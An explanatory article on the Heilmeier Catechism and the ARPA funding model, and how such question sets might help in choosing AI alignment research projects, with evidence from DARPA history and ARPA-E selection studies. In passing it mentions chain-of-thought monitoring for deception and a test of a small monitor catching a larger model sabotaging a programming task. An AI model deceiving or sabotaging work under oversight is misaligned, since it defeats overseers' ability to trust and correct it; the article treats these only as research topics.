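# Structured questions for choosing alignment research projects

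## What are structured project-selection questions?

Structured project-selection questions are a fixed list of questions, about matters such as the goal, cost and test of success, that must be answered for every proposed project before anyone picks it. They are one tool for choosing among AI alignment projects, where there are more candidates than people to carry them out and it may take years to learn whether a choice was right. The best-known list is the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) uses to evaluate proposed research programmes.

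The 2025 edition of Arb Research's yearly survey of technical AI safety covers about 70 lines of work, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people were doing technical safety work in September 2025, or fewer than nine per line. That count includes only organisations known for safety work, and commenters objected that it misses many academics who do the same work under other names. Even three times as many people would be only about 25 per line.

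It also takes a long time to judge results. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, found that some goals of early AI research took much longer to reach than researchers had expected.

### Alignment research, agendas and projects

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It overlaps heavily with technical AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* defines more broadly as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world.

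An agenda is a line of work made up of many projects with a shared aim. It usually spans several organisations, and it may be held together by a method, a goal or just the ties among the people involved. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers look for signs of deception in the reasoning an AI system writes out before it answers. The 2025 survey lists 17 outputs under that heading. A project is one bounded piece of an agenda, with a team, a budget and an end, such as a six-month test of whether a small monitoring model can detect a larger one sabotaging a programming task.

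The difference between a project and an agenda matters because some questions suit only one of them. "How long will it take?" has a sensible answer for the six-month test but hardly any for chain-of-thought monitoring as a whole. "Who cares?" suits the agenda better, because a small test of a monitor matters mainly if monitoring matters.

### The Heilmeier Catechism

George Heilmeier (1936–2014) was an American electrical engineer who demonstrated the first working liquid crystal display at RCA Laboratories in the 1960s (Cheung and Howell, 2017, *George H. Heilmeier*). He ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, then became an executive at Texas Instruments and later head of Bellcore, the joint research company of the regional US telephone companies. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled that the questions grew out of arguments over which projects to keep, in which staff criticised one another's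 work and agreed on a standing set. Heilmeier also read every funding order before signing it, a habit that some earlier directors had dropped.

The list in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, with the longer questions in paraphrase, runs as follows.

1. *What are you trying to do?* The answer must contain no jargon. A proposer who cannot manage that may not have settled on an aim, or may be dressing up a small one.
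2. *How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?* Trouble here suggests that the proposer does not know the earlier work, or that existing methods are good enough.
3. *What is new in your approach, and why do you expect it to succeed?* Someone who describes only the novelty has given no reason to prefer this idea to any other untried one.
4. *Who cares, and what difference will success make?* If the answer is thin, the project could go perfectly and change nothing outside the laboratory.
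5. *What are the risks?* A generic list usually means that the proposer has not looked for the step most likely to fail.
6. *How much will it cost?* A round guess is a sign that nobody has worked out the staff, equipment and computing time.
7. *How long will it take?* Without dates, the proposer has probably not divided the work into steps.
8. *What are the mid-term and final "exams"?* An exam is a test, named in advance, that shows midway or at the end whether the project has succeeded. A proposer who cannot name one will be free to call almost any result a success.

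A weak answer is only a hint that a project is weak, since good researchers sometimes write bad proposals. Strong answers can also mislead, because the opening question requires a goal but not the problem behind it. A programme can therefore reach its goal and leave the problem unsolved. Vincent Sabio, a former DARPA programme manager, pointed out this gap in an online discussion among veterans of such agencies, which The Learning Agency summarised. He would add the question "What problem are you trying to solve?" In alignment, for example, a team could raise a model's score on an honesty test without making the model any more honest outside the test.

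Other versions of the list share nearly the same core questions. Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism*, on a Caltech website, has seven questions because it merges cost and duration, and it attributes them to Heilmeier only tentatively. Cheung and Howell list nine, with "Who cares?" as a separate question. IndustryWeek's *1993 Tech Leader* (1993), a profile from his years at Bellcore, also lists nine, with "How do our customers get paid?" as the extra question. In his 2007 recollection, Heilmeier asked what difference a project would make to national security and whether the proposer had a plan for reducing the risks. ARPA-H (2024), the US health research agency built on DARPA's model, keeps DARPA's eight questions and adds one on equitable access and one on how outsiders might misperceive or misuse the programme. The versions differ mostly in who is supposed to benefit and who might be harmed,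 and anyone adapting the list to alignment would have to settle those points again.

### Three uses of a question set

The same eight questions can do quite different jobs, depending on who answers them and who reads the answers.

A researcher can use these questions as a self-check, alone or with colleagues, before asking for funding. An honest "I don't know" does no harm at that stage and may be the most useful answer. Heilmeier said in 2007 that some DARPA office directors still carried the questions on the back of their business cards. Joshua Elliott, another former programme manager in the Learning Agency's discussion, thinks the point of such aids is "to force you to iterate and edit your thoughts."

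When the list is used as a proposal form, applicants answer it in writing for a funder. Stu Personick, whose tribute Cheung and Howell include, wanted the answers to be a mandatory section of every research proposal and every doctoral student's thesis plan. Unlike a researcher checking a private plan, an applicant has a motive to make weak answers look strong.

With a scoring sheet, the reviewer also marks each answer, and the marks help decide who gets funded. The Catechism has no marks, weights or pass level, so an organisation that wants to score with it must invent them. If the marks for its eight questions are simply added up, a project that solves a problem nobody has could still score well because of its cost, schedule and clarity. The Learning Agency quotes former DARPA managers who describe a looser use of the questions. Bob Douglass calls them a useful first filter, after which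 leaders turn to matters specific to their field, such as law, ethics and privacy. Steven Buchsbaum calls them a "useful conversation starter".

### Four ways a question set might help

The most obvious benefit of these questions is dropping bad projects. The answers may show that somebody has already solved the problem, or that success would change nothing. This works only if the answers separate good projects from bad ones and someone has the authority and the will to reject a project.

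Heilmeier put more weight on reshaping vague projects than on rejecting them. When DARPA's interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, he did not remember, and said a better question was how many had changed as a result of the discussion. If he was right, a funder who counts only rejections will miss most of the effect, because a proposal may survive with a narrower aim, an earlier test or a different customer.

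A question set might also make proposals easier to compare. Applicants writing free-form proposals tend to emphasize whatever they find most flattering. With a fixed list, they all have to state a cost, a duration and a test. A reader can then compare a study of AI monitoring with mathematical work on the nature of agency and see which is cheaper and which will finish sooner, but must still judge which would make more difference.

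The last benefit is deciding in advance when to stop, and DARPA learned the consequences of neglecting this in speech recognition. In 1971 the agency began a programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech, at $3 million a year for five years, with a second five years in prospect. Lawrence Roberts, who started it, wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers proposed 1,000 words, from a few speakers in a quiet room on a restricted subject. By the end, according to the National Research Council, a system from Carnegie Mellon University had come closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out the details of the testing at the outset, and people disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. Some DARPA managers thought it had failed, and the agency ended it without the second phase. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*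 holds that the programme had met its milestones. The organisers' numerical target was not enough to settle the question, because an exam also has to specify how the result will be measured.

When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on evaluation methods beforehand. The best techniques then spread quickly from group to group, although the National Research Council says the shared tests may have narrowed the range of approaches. Even a clearer test in 1976 would not have settled what the first programme was worth, because the leading commercial dictation software of the late 1990s, from Dragon Systems, descended directly from work that two graduate students did at Carnegie Mellon under that programme.

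### Work that is hard to describe

The main worry about question sets is that they favour work that is easy to describe. AI researchers had a similar dispute with Heilmeier. J.C.R. Licklider, who then ran DARPA's computing office, wrote to the researchers it funded that Heilmeier, the new director, was devaluing basic research. Licklider (1975) wrote in *Retransmission of 'Easter Message' Earlier Sent to 'Ernest'* that everyone in his own circle took it as an axiom that computers able to understand language would matter enormously to the military. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed the work and would fund it now.

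The message admits that the researchers' position was weak. DARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI over more than ten years, and most people in a position to say what national defence had got for it answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". Licklider thought this unfair and credited AI research with, among other things, a large part of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Time-sharing is a benefit outside AI itself, and a proposer would probably have struggled to predict it when answering "what difference will success make?"

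Heilmeier remembered researchers who submitted no interesting proposals, wrote no reports that let him judge progress, and expected the money anyway. He gave them practical problems, such as identifying a Morse code operator from their keying rhythm and automating the work of Navy analysts who could spot a submarine in a sonar trace by eye. By his account they were "reasonably successful", and DARPA kept funding basic research in exchange.

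Much of this dispute concerned near-term military use, which is a stricter demand than anything in the eight questions. Telepolis reports a later remark by Licklider that is closer to the worry about description. Licklider said that Heilmeier wanted to understand AI the way he understood liquid crystal displays, which was impossible at the time, and that things would have gone better if Licklider had been able to give "a physicist's presentation on it". On that view, the research suffered because nobody could yet explain it in the form the director trusted.

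Alignment has a similar divide. The 2025 survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that somebody could already write a paper on. In project selection, legible work is work whose value an outsider can readily see from a written proposal. A monitoring project, for example, can be judged by the share of sabotage attempts the monitor catches. Agent foundations, which seeks philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions for ideas such as agency and abstraction, has no equally obvious measure. If some necessary part of the alignment problem can be addressed only by work of that kind, a strict question set could make the selection worse even as every chosen proposal looked better.

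Christian Macedonia, also a former DARPA programme manager, suggested to The Learning Agency a further question that would let people proposing a programme claim exemption from the framework and explain why. This would allow unusual ideas to be considered even if they didn't fit the framework. Somebody would still have to judge the explanation, though, because people with muddled projects could claim exemption just as easily.

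### What counts as an improvement

UC Davis' *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, a guide for grant applicants, says that answering the questions will produce "a much stronger proposal". That may well be true, but a stronger proposal doesn't necessarily lead to better research. Suppose a funder can afford ten projects. If every applicant writes more clearly, but the same ten win and do the same work as before, the proposals are easier to read but the research is no better.

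A question set improves the choice of alignment projects only if it leads the same people, with the same money, to produce findings and methods that do more to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The time researchers spend answering the questions and reviewers spend reading the answers counts against that gain.

That standard is hard to apply even to the original case, because nobody ran DARPA without the questions for comparison. When asked in 2007 whether the questions had a major impact on quality and relevance, Heilmeier said they had some influence on quality, then immediately mentioned the better people DARPA had begun to attract. The agency's successes under him, including the first stealth aircraft, came from those people as well as from the questions.

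## How do DARPA and the agencies modelled on it use such questions?

DARPA applies the Heilmeier Catechism mainly to whole programmes, before it has chosen any projects, and usually one of its own staff has to answer its questions. A programme is a group of projects that share a budget and tackle one technical challenge. A programme manager designs each one, picks the teams and manages their work. This way of funding research is called the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name.

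Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) report in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that DARPA had roughly 100 programme managers and about $3 billion a year for outside research. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version, began work in 2009 and is far smaller, but it has given outsiders much more access to its records.

### Designing and pitching a programme

DARPA hires programme managers from universities, companies and other parts of government for three to five years. ARPA-E calls them "program directors", and candidates for the job pitch an idea for a programme in their interview. Almost all new programmes there began with such a pitch, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*.

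The new manager then looks for a gap that neither companies nor other agencies are likely to fill. To find one, the manager reads the literature, visits laboratories and asks other officials what they already fund. One of ARPA-E's first managers spent six months canvassing people who work on electricity grids. Another told the National Academies' reviewers that a good sign is when "you get blank stares or they say 'that will never work'". Researchers and industry experts then meet at a workshop to discuss which targets would be hard but reachable. At DARPA, managers also ask military liaison officers what the services need. This process can take up to 18 months of a three-year contract, so an ARPA-E manager typically creates only one programme.

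Managers answer the set questions at the end of this work. After the workshop, an ARPA-E manager must answer a standard list satisfactorily before proposing a programme. DARPA applies the Catechism to every proposed programme, and ARPA-H describes it as an aid for agency officials. In Heilmeier's time, office directors and programme managers had to have their answers ready before he would sign, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of DARPA's later AI work. Before answering, a manager may have spent a year finding out who cares and what current practice cannot do, while an applicant who gets the same questions on a form has seldom had that long.

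At ARPA-E, all the programme managers then debate the proposer's answers, a practice the agency calls "constructive confrontation", and the proposer revises the plan before the director decides. Jennifer Gerbi, acting director from 2021 to 2023, describes the practice in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She had managers respond to criticism in an open forum after their pitch, and found that this soon showed when ego was driving a proposal. She also thinks fixed terms make the criticism franker, because colleagues who will all leave within a few years are not competing for promotion.

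### Choosing and managing projects

Once the director approves a programme, the agency publishes a call for proposals. ARPA-E's first call, in 2009, drew 3,700 short concept papers. The agency invited 334 full applications and chose 37 projects, or 1% of the ideas submitted. The short first round saves most applicants the work of writing a full proposal.

ARPA-E's scoring criteria cover many of the same topics as the Catechism, though applicants do not answer the Catechism itself. Outside reviewers give 30% of the marks for the technology's likely impact, 30% for scientific and technical merit, 30% for the team's qualifications (which the Catechism has no question about) and 10% for the management plan, which includes the budget, schedule and major milestones. A good plan can therefore do little to raise the score of a weak idea, whereas it would count for more if the Catechism's eight questions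 were marked equally and added up.

The programme manager does not have to follow even these scores. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded from 2009 to 2015 would have been rejected under a cut-off based on reviewers' average scores. Managers also read the reviewers' written comments, to which applicants may reply, usually in four pages or less. DARPA does not show applicants its reviews.

The exams matter most after selection, during about 90 days of negotiation. ARPA-E staff and the team work backward from the result they hope for to set a series of go/no-go milestones, usually beginning early in the second year. Teams tend to propose targets they already expect to meet, and the agency pushes them "to the edge, but not over". The final agreement lets ARPA-E redirect, suspend or end a project that misses its milestones.

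In practice, ARPA-E is more lenient than the phrase "go/no-go" suggests. Managers can renegotiate a milestone if they still see a clear path to the final aim. By May 2015 the agency had funded roughly 400 projects and ended 21 of them early for missed milestones, although many of the rest were still running. Closing a project can be awkward because its leaders may be the manager's peers or a future employer. Gerbi says it helps that managers can move the money to a more promising project.

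### BEEST and other programmes with numerical targets

One of ARPA-E's earliest programmes, Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation (BEEST), divided $32.4 million among ten projects to develop better batteries for vehicles. It set targets for both cost and energy density, which is the energy a battery holds for its weight or volume. A programme of this kind needs both targets, because a team with only one could meet it by building a battery that was too expensive or too heavy for a car.

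GRIDS, a companion programme for storing electricity on the grid, began in 2010 and spent $34 million on 12 projects. To qualify for funding, applicants had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which would have been a radical drop. Azoulay and colleagues report that the battery industry later adopted the threshold as its own benchmark.

ARPA-E's solar programme MOSAIC, announced in 2014, had a longer list of targets. For one type of panel, teams had to turn more than 30% of the sunlight into electricity, at a production cost below $125 per square metre, in an array less than 2.5 centimetres high that would lose less than 1% of its performance a year. For a second type, with sun-tracking parts built into the panel, the agency allowed $150 per square metre and kept the other limits. Eleven projects shared $24 million. With targets this specific, a programme manager can tell fairly quickly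 whether a team is making progress.

### Four elements that may work only together

Azoulay and colleagues identify four elements of the ARPA model:

- *Organisational flexibility.* The agency has few layers of management, its own budget, fixed-term staff and freedom from normal civil service hiring rules.
- *Bottom-up programme design.* Programme managers, rather than senior officials, find the technical gaps and propose how to fill them.
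- *Discretion in project selection.* Managers use their own judgement and may overrule outside reviewers.
- *Active project management.* Managers set milestones, follow progress closely and change or end projects along the way.

Managers and directors use the Catechism, which is not on this list, during programme design. Its last question leads into active management.

Azoulay and colleagues propose that each of the four elements is worth more when the others are present, so they expect an organisation that adopts only some of them to do less well than one that adopts all four. For instance, a manager who funds a project that reviewers dislike takes a large risk, and the power to stop the project limits the damage. All four elements depend on talented staff with real authority.

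If they are right, borrowing the questions alone may achieve little. A foundation could ask every applicant for a mid-term exam and still have nobody with the time to check the result or the authority to act on it. Heilmeier held a similar view of the agency as a whole. He told DARPA in 2007 that its success required all four of good people, ideas, flexibility and resources, and he did not include his questions in that list.

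Some failed imitations fit this argument. Congress gave the Homeland Security Department its own version of DARPA in 2002, with a similar mandate, but the department controlled it closely and for most of its existence limited it to conventional projects of moderate risk. The Energy Department ran an office for novel, high-risk research from 1977 to 2000, inside the normal bureaucracy, and it never achieved the transformational results it sought. But both were also tiny. The Homeland Security agency had $38 million in 2007, when DARPA had $3.1 billion, so lack of money may explain these failures as much as lack of freedom does.

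Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested the argument for research programmes. The argument is also about agencies, and a researcher who uses the questions to check a private plan needs none of the four elements. DARPA itself has not always managed projects closely, which is a bigger problem for the argument.

### Strict and loose periods at DARPA

In the 1960s DARPA's directors gave staff wide freedom, and staff funded people they trusted. Licklider, in his first spell as head of the computing office, helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, a large time-sharing project at MIT. He then apparently reviewed the proposal alone before sending it up for approval, and he later left government and directed the project. Roland finds surprisingly little complaint about such conflicts of interest, partly because the results were so good. The ARPANET, the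 forerunner of the internet, came out of this period, though the military had not requested it.

Congress then demanded more direct military use. A 1970 law barred the Defense Department from funding basic research. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. DARPA began moving towards applied work under Heilmeier's predecessor, Stephen Lukasik, as Telepolis notes, and Heilmeier sped up the change. Between 1975 and 1977 he put much more weight on milestones and go/no-go reviews. His successor, Robert Fossum, did not share Heilmeier's attachment to the Catechism.

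By the 1990s DARPA was again issuing broad calls for proposals and relying on choosing the right people. After 2001, under Tony Tether, it again made more use of dated go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. The share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by half in those years. The milestones can't fully explain that drop, because Tether also moved the agency's focus towards turning existing discoveries into military technology. Heilmeier thought in 2007 that DARPA was "at the top of its game".

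This history does not show that either style is better, since the ARPANET came from a loose period and the first stealth aircraft from a strict one. For exploratory science, some evidence favours freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute lets its scientists choose and change their own research directions. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Azoulay which found that these scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose grants from the National Institutes of Health had pre-defined aims. Defenders of the ARPA model can reply that it gives the programme manager, rather than the researcher, the freedom to try an odd idea and fail, but the strength of that reply depends on how good the manager is.

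### How AI researchers received the questions

Most federal support for AI research came from DARPA and other defence offices, according to the National Academies, so AI researchers had good reason to worry about a stricter DARPA. Roland's version of the Catechism has only six questions, and half of them concern measures of success, milestones and signs of progress. Roland considers the list reasonable but reports that Heilmeier applied it with "draconian enthusiasm". When researchers told Heilmeier that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself.

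People whose work was close to practical use had little trouble. Robert Kahn, who managed DARPA's work on computer networks, could point to systems the military already used. It probably helped that he and Heilmeier had been graduate students together at Princeton. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research at Stanford, had a harder time with his work on formal reasoning. In August 1975 DARPA's computing office sent him a partial response to his latest proposal. The exchange includes a message from Russell (1975), an army colonel and physicist who soon became the office's head. DARPA's leaders were unwilling to spend so much on the subject, because understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems".

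Researchers also tried to give Heilmeier what he wanted. *A Look up the Road to AI*, a note that circulated among them in April 1975, tried to trace chains from AI science through technology to military applications.

In the early 1970s the computing office spent about 60% of its budget on basic research and 40% on applied work. By 1980 the split was 42% to 58%, and its total budget had stagnated under Heilmeier. Roland says that by all accounts the pressure forced some useful reforms on AI research, though the researchers found it "a bitter pill". The damage to the field as a whole was limited. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily throughout the 1970s.

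Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, gave the researchers' side of the episode in a 1991 interview with the historian Norberg. Newell remembered Heilmeier summoning DARPA-funded researchers to Washington and lecturing them for several hours on how things would be. He said nobody answered back and Heilmeier "totally cowed" them. Other participants told Norberg about a meeting where researchers challenged Heilmeier, but it is unclear whether they meant the same one.

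Newell attributes the bad feeling more to people than to the questions. The computing office's earlier heads had been leading scientists, so researchers who disagreed with them still trusted their scientific taste. Heilmeier came from electronics, and when Licklider left, Heilmeier appointed Colonel Russell without consulting the field. The choice shocked researchers at first, though they came to regard Russell as reasonable.

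Newell did not object to exams in general. He had helped to set the targets for DARPA's first speech recognition programme and later chaired its steering committee. By his account, the targets were about 15 precise specifications. The committee visited every laboratory, dropped a couple of them halfway through ("We killed our friends") and tested the remaining systems at the end. Two passed, both from Carnegie Mellon. Newell, who worked at Carnegie Mellon and so was not a neutral judge, believed that much of the programme's success came from the fixed targets and the final contest.

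The sources disagree about why Heilmeier cut speech funding. Roland writes that the work had missed its benchmarks. Newell, who admitted his memory was dim, thought Heilmeier had taken the money meant for a second phase to rescue a software programme that Congress had refused to fund. If Newell is right, meeting the benchmarks did not protect the researchers, because nobody had promised them anything for doing so.

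DARPA also tried the same format on automatic programming, meaning software that writes software, and Newell said it failed. The speech researchers had badly wanted to return to a subject that had lost its funding, and they accepted common targets to do so. The automatic programming researchers already had their own projects and treated the new programme as a way to fund them. Common exams seem to work best among people who already share the goal.

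### Does alignment suit the model?

Azoulay and colleagues argue that a field needs a mission with measurable goals, a technology at an early stage, and a gap left by companies and other funders to suit an ARPA-style agency. They doubt that the US BRAIN Initiative's goals are measurable, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. In alignment research, progress is similarly hard to measure in agent foundations but much easier to measure in monitoring.

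"Early stage" here means the bottom of an S-shaped curve of performance against research effort, where progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as a technology matures. The ARPA model suits this stage, when a technique exists but few people have explored it and there is plenty of room to improve it. Much alignment work seems to be at this stage, because so few researchers work on each line of research that most of it can hardly be exhausted. Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good example, since researchers have a working method and many obvious ways to improve it.

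Agent foundations is too early for the curve, because it has not yet produced a technique whose performance anyone could plot. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model is a poor fit for basic research whose intermediate goals are hard to define. That is a reason to fund such work differently, perhaps with long grants and little oversight, rather than a reason to value it less. Small refinements to training methods that AI companies already use on their products come too late on the curve.

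The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. Eighteen months of design and three years of research take four and a half years, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. A target that looked ambitious at the pitch could be trivial or irrelevant by the end. An alignment funder would probably do better with something like ARPA-E's proof-of-concept projects, which last 6 to 18 months and cost less than $1 million.

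Judging what research is being neglected is harder. Companies underinvest in research when most of the benefit goes to others, and national security is a classic case. New energy technology faces different obstacles, because it needs a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start. Start-ups with promising drugs have an easier path, because large firms regularly buy them.

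Alignment research falls on both sides of this line. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions, so they employ alignment researchers to do it. They have much weaker reasons to pay for work that mainly protects the rest of the world, or that might show a profitable model to be unsafe to release. A new method also does little good unless the few companies that build the most capable systems adopt it. ARPA-E faces a similar problem because it has no single customer like the military. It requires each team to write a plan for reaching the market and has 13 advisers to help, yet a National Academies committee concluded that this part of the agency needed rethinking.

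Applicants to ARPA-E must explain why other funders will not support their project, a question the Catechism lacks. This may be one of the most useful questions for an alignment funder outside the AI companies, because funding work that a company would have done anyway adds very little safety.

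## Did ARPA-E's way of choosing projects produce better ones?

ARPA-E is a good place to test the ARPA model because its records show both which projects its programme managers chose and which ones a conventional agency would have chosen using the outside reviewers' scores. On early measures such as patents and publications, the projects that managers chose despite their scores did about as well as the others. Managers took the risk in the hope of more breakthroughs, and nobody knows yet whether these projects will produce them.

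### What scores alone would have chosen

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 full proposals that researchers and companies submitted to 33 ARPA-E programmes between 2009 and 2015. It leaves out the agency's open calls, where several managers choose together among unrelated technologies. Typically, three reviewers each scored a proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, scientific merit, team and management plan. Goldstein and Kearney combined the four scores using the agency's weights, then averaged the totals across reviewers. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

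They worked out which proposals each programme would have selected by average score alone, keeping the number of selections the same. For the BEEST battery programme, their data include 74 proposals and nine selections, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest score. They call a project "promoted" if ARPA-E selected it from below the cut-off. They repeated the comparison using each proposal's lowest score, which favours proposals that no reviewer dislikes, and its highest score, which favours proposals that at least one reviewer loves.

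Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% fell below the cut-off for average reviewer scores, 52% below the cut-off for lowest scores, and 47% below the cut-off for highest scores. If managers had picked at random, about 69% would have fallen below each cut-off, because ARPA-E turned down that share of proposals. Managers therefore agreed with the reviewers only somewhat more often than chance would predict.

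ARPA-E's records can only help a funder decide whether to add up reviewers' scores or let an expert choose. Reviewers judged the proposals on the same criteria, and managers had to answer the agency's standard questions before they could propose a programme. ARPA-E had no comparison group of projects chosen without set questions, so we can't tell from the records whether the questions helped.

### What the managers preferred

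An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 if ARPA-E had strictly followed the ranking. Scores for impact and merit predicted selection, but scores for the team and the management plan had little or no connection with it. Good answers on cost, duration and exams, which are part of the management plan, therefore seem to have made little difference at this stage. The management plan score is a crude measure, though, because before 2014 reviewers could only mark the plan "yes" or "no".

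Managers also tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each proposal's scores, which is larger when the scores are further apart. The average was 0.74 points. Among proposals with the same average score, an extra point of standard deviation was associated with a chance of selection 14 percentage points higher. That result was no longer statistically significant when they excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews.

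There is better evidence that a proposal benefits from having a champion, meaning a reviewer who rates it highly. When Goldstein and Kearney looked at the highest and lowest scores together, each extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no clear difference. Some of this effect reflected general approval of the proposal, because it fell to about 6 points once they also allowed for the middle score. The effect was larger and clearer among proposals with at least three reviews.

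Several managers said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the written comments. Goldstein and Kearney therefore counted how often 15 adjectives appeared in those comments, and only "creative" clearly predicted selection after accounting for the score. A proposal's chance of selection was 38 percentage points higher if every reviewer used the word. But it appeared in only 2% of reviews, and with 15 words tested, one could easily seem predictive by luck.

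Managers also wanted a variety of approaches, so that at least one might reach the target. BEEST included new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. A reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't judge what each would add to the mix, and neither can a funder who ranks proposals by individual score.

### How the promoted projects turned out

Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with the rest, adjusting for programme, initial budget and type of organisation. They looked at publications, patent applications and "market engagement", which includes private funding, new companies and commercial products. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

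| Early result | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for projects below the average-score cut-off | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4 points | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −2 points | −16 to +13 |

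None of these differences is statistically significant, but the ranges are wide. The data are consistent with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 percentage points more likely to produce a patent application. Tests using the number of papers, highly cited papers, patents granted and private money raised also found no clear difference.

In two of the 15 main comparisons, the projects that managers promoted did worse. Projects they promoted even though at least one reviewer had given a low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce any of the three results. This may be chance, given that there were 15 comparisons, or a harsh reviewer may sometimes have noticed a real problem.

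The bigger difficulty is that the promoted projects took the places of higher-scoring proposals that ARPA-E never funded, and nobody knows what those would have produced. If they would have done worse than the promoted projects, the managers saw something that the reviewers missed, but if they would have done just as well, the managers' judgement gained nothing in the short term. The results suggest that a low average score is a poor reason to reject a project that an expert manager likes. They don't show that low-scoring proposals in general are as good as high-scoring ones, because managers funded only the low-scoring ones they preferred.

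### Extending, cutting and ending projects

Managers kept using their discretion after selecting projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied this in *Know when to fold ‘em*, using the agency's internal data. They found that managers often changed projects, especially the timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that managers shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up a similar size. Because the comparison accounts for size, this fits the idea that managers cut the weaker projects. It is also possible that the cuts disrupted work that would otherwise have succeeded.

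The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives figures for this process. Each quarter, managers rated every project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed go/no-go milestones and might not recover. Green made up 55% of the ratings, yellow 38% and red 7%. Red ratings were often temporary, and about a third of the projects with one had improved by the next quarter. Managers rarely ended a project early. On average, they extended projects by half a year and added $0.2 million to their budgets.

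At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted along the way. Managers sometimes relaxed targets that a team had missed, but they might also make later targets harder if a team met the earlier ones easily. The milestone reviews therefore served more as regular occasions for an expert to decide what to do next than as pass-or-fail tests.

Because managers serve fixed terms, about 70% of projects changed managers at least once. The National Academies committee found no evidence that these changes harmed projects. That is a little surprising, given how heavily the model relies on individual judgement, and it suggests that a project can do well without the person who chose it.

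### The start-ups and the agency's objection

In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 and compared them with 1,262 other young clean-technology companies in the United States. The others included some that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly "encouraged", which suggests they had come fairly close to winning.

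From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E start-ups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a likely range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. The difference remained after adjusting for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. Rejected applicants did not file successful applications at a higher rate than similar companies.

The business results were less impressive, with no clear difference between the ARPA-E start-ups and similar companies in venture capital raised by 2017, survival to 2019, or the chance of being bought or going public. The sample was too small to settle the matter, since the ARPA-E start-ups likely raised anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar companies. The rejected applicants did much worse, raising about a tenth as much as similar companies.

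ARPA-E's money and advice may have made its start-ups more inventive, or its managers may have picked companies that would have patented more anyway. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the agency did not assign awards at random. The second explanation would be stronger support for expert judgement, because it would mean that managers can recognise inventive companies in advance. Patents are also a doubtful measure of inventiveness, since managers can encourage teams to file them.

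An ARPA-E spokesperson objected in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects. The main example was QuantumScape, a battery company that came from an ARPA-E project at Stanford and was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first managers, calculated that adding such spin-offs and some investments the study had missed would nearly double the start-ups' venture capital total of $984 million. Danielson was not neutral, because he worked for an investment firm with stakes in ten ARPA-E start-ups, including QuantumScape.

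Goldstein replied that the study covered only companies that already existed when they won their awards, so that it could compare similar companies. Adding spin-offs only to ARPA-E's side would make the comparison unfair, but leaving them out removes some of the agency's biggest successes. Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, had a different complaint, telling Physics Today that the agency's job was breakthrough research that could lead to new industries, and that it was never meant to create businesses.

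### The official reviews

The 2017 assessment by the National Academies was favourable. The committee found no evidence that managers' discretion had led to poorer outcomes, but it thought too few projects had been completed for a proper statistical test. MIT Technology Review reported that the committee advised against reforms that would push the agency towards easier, short-term results. According to Physics Today, the committee's main criticism was that ARPA-E might be too selective in funding only work that managers considered transformative.

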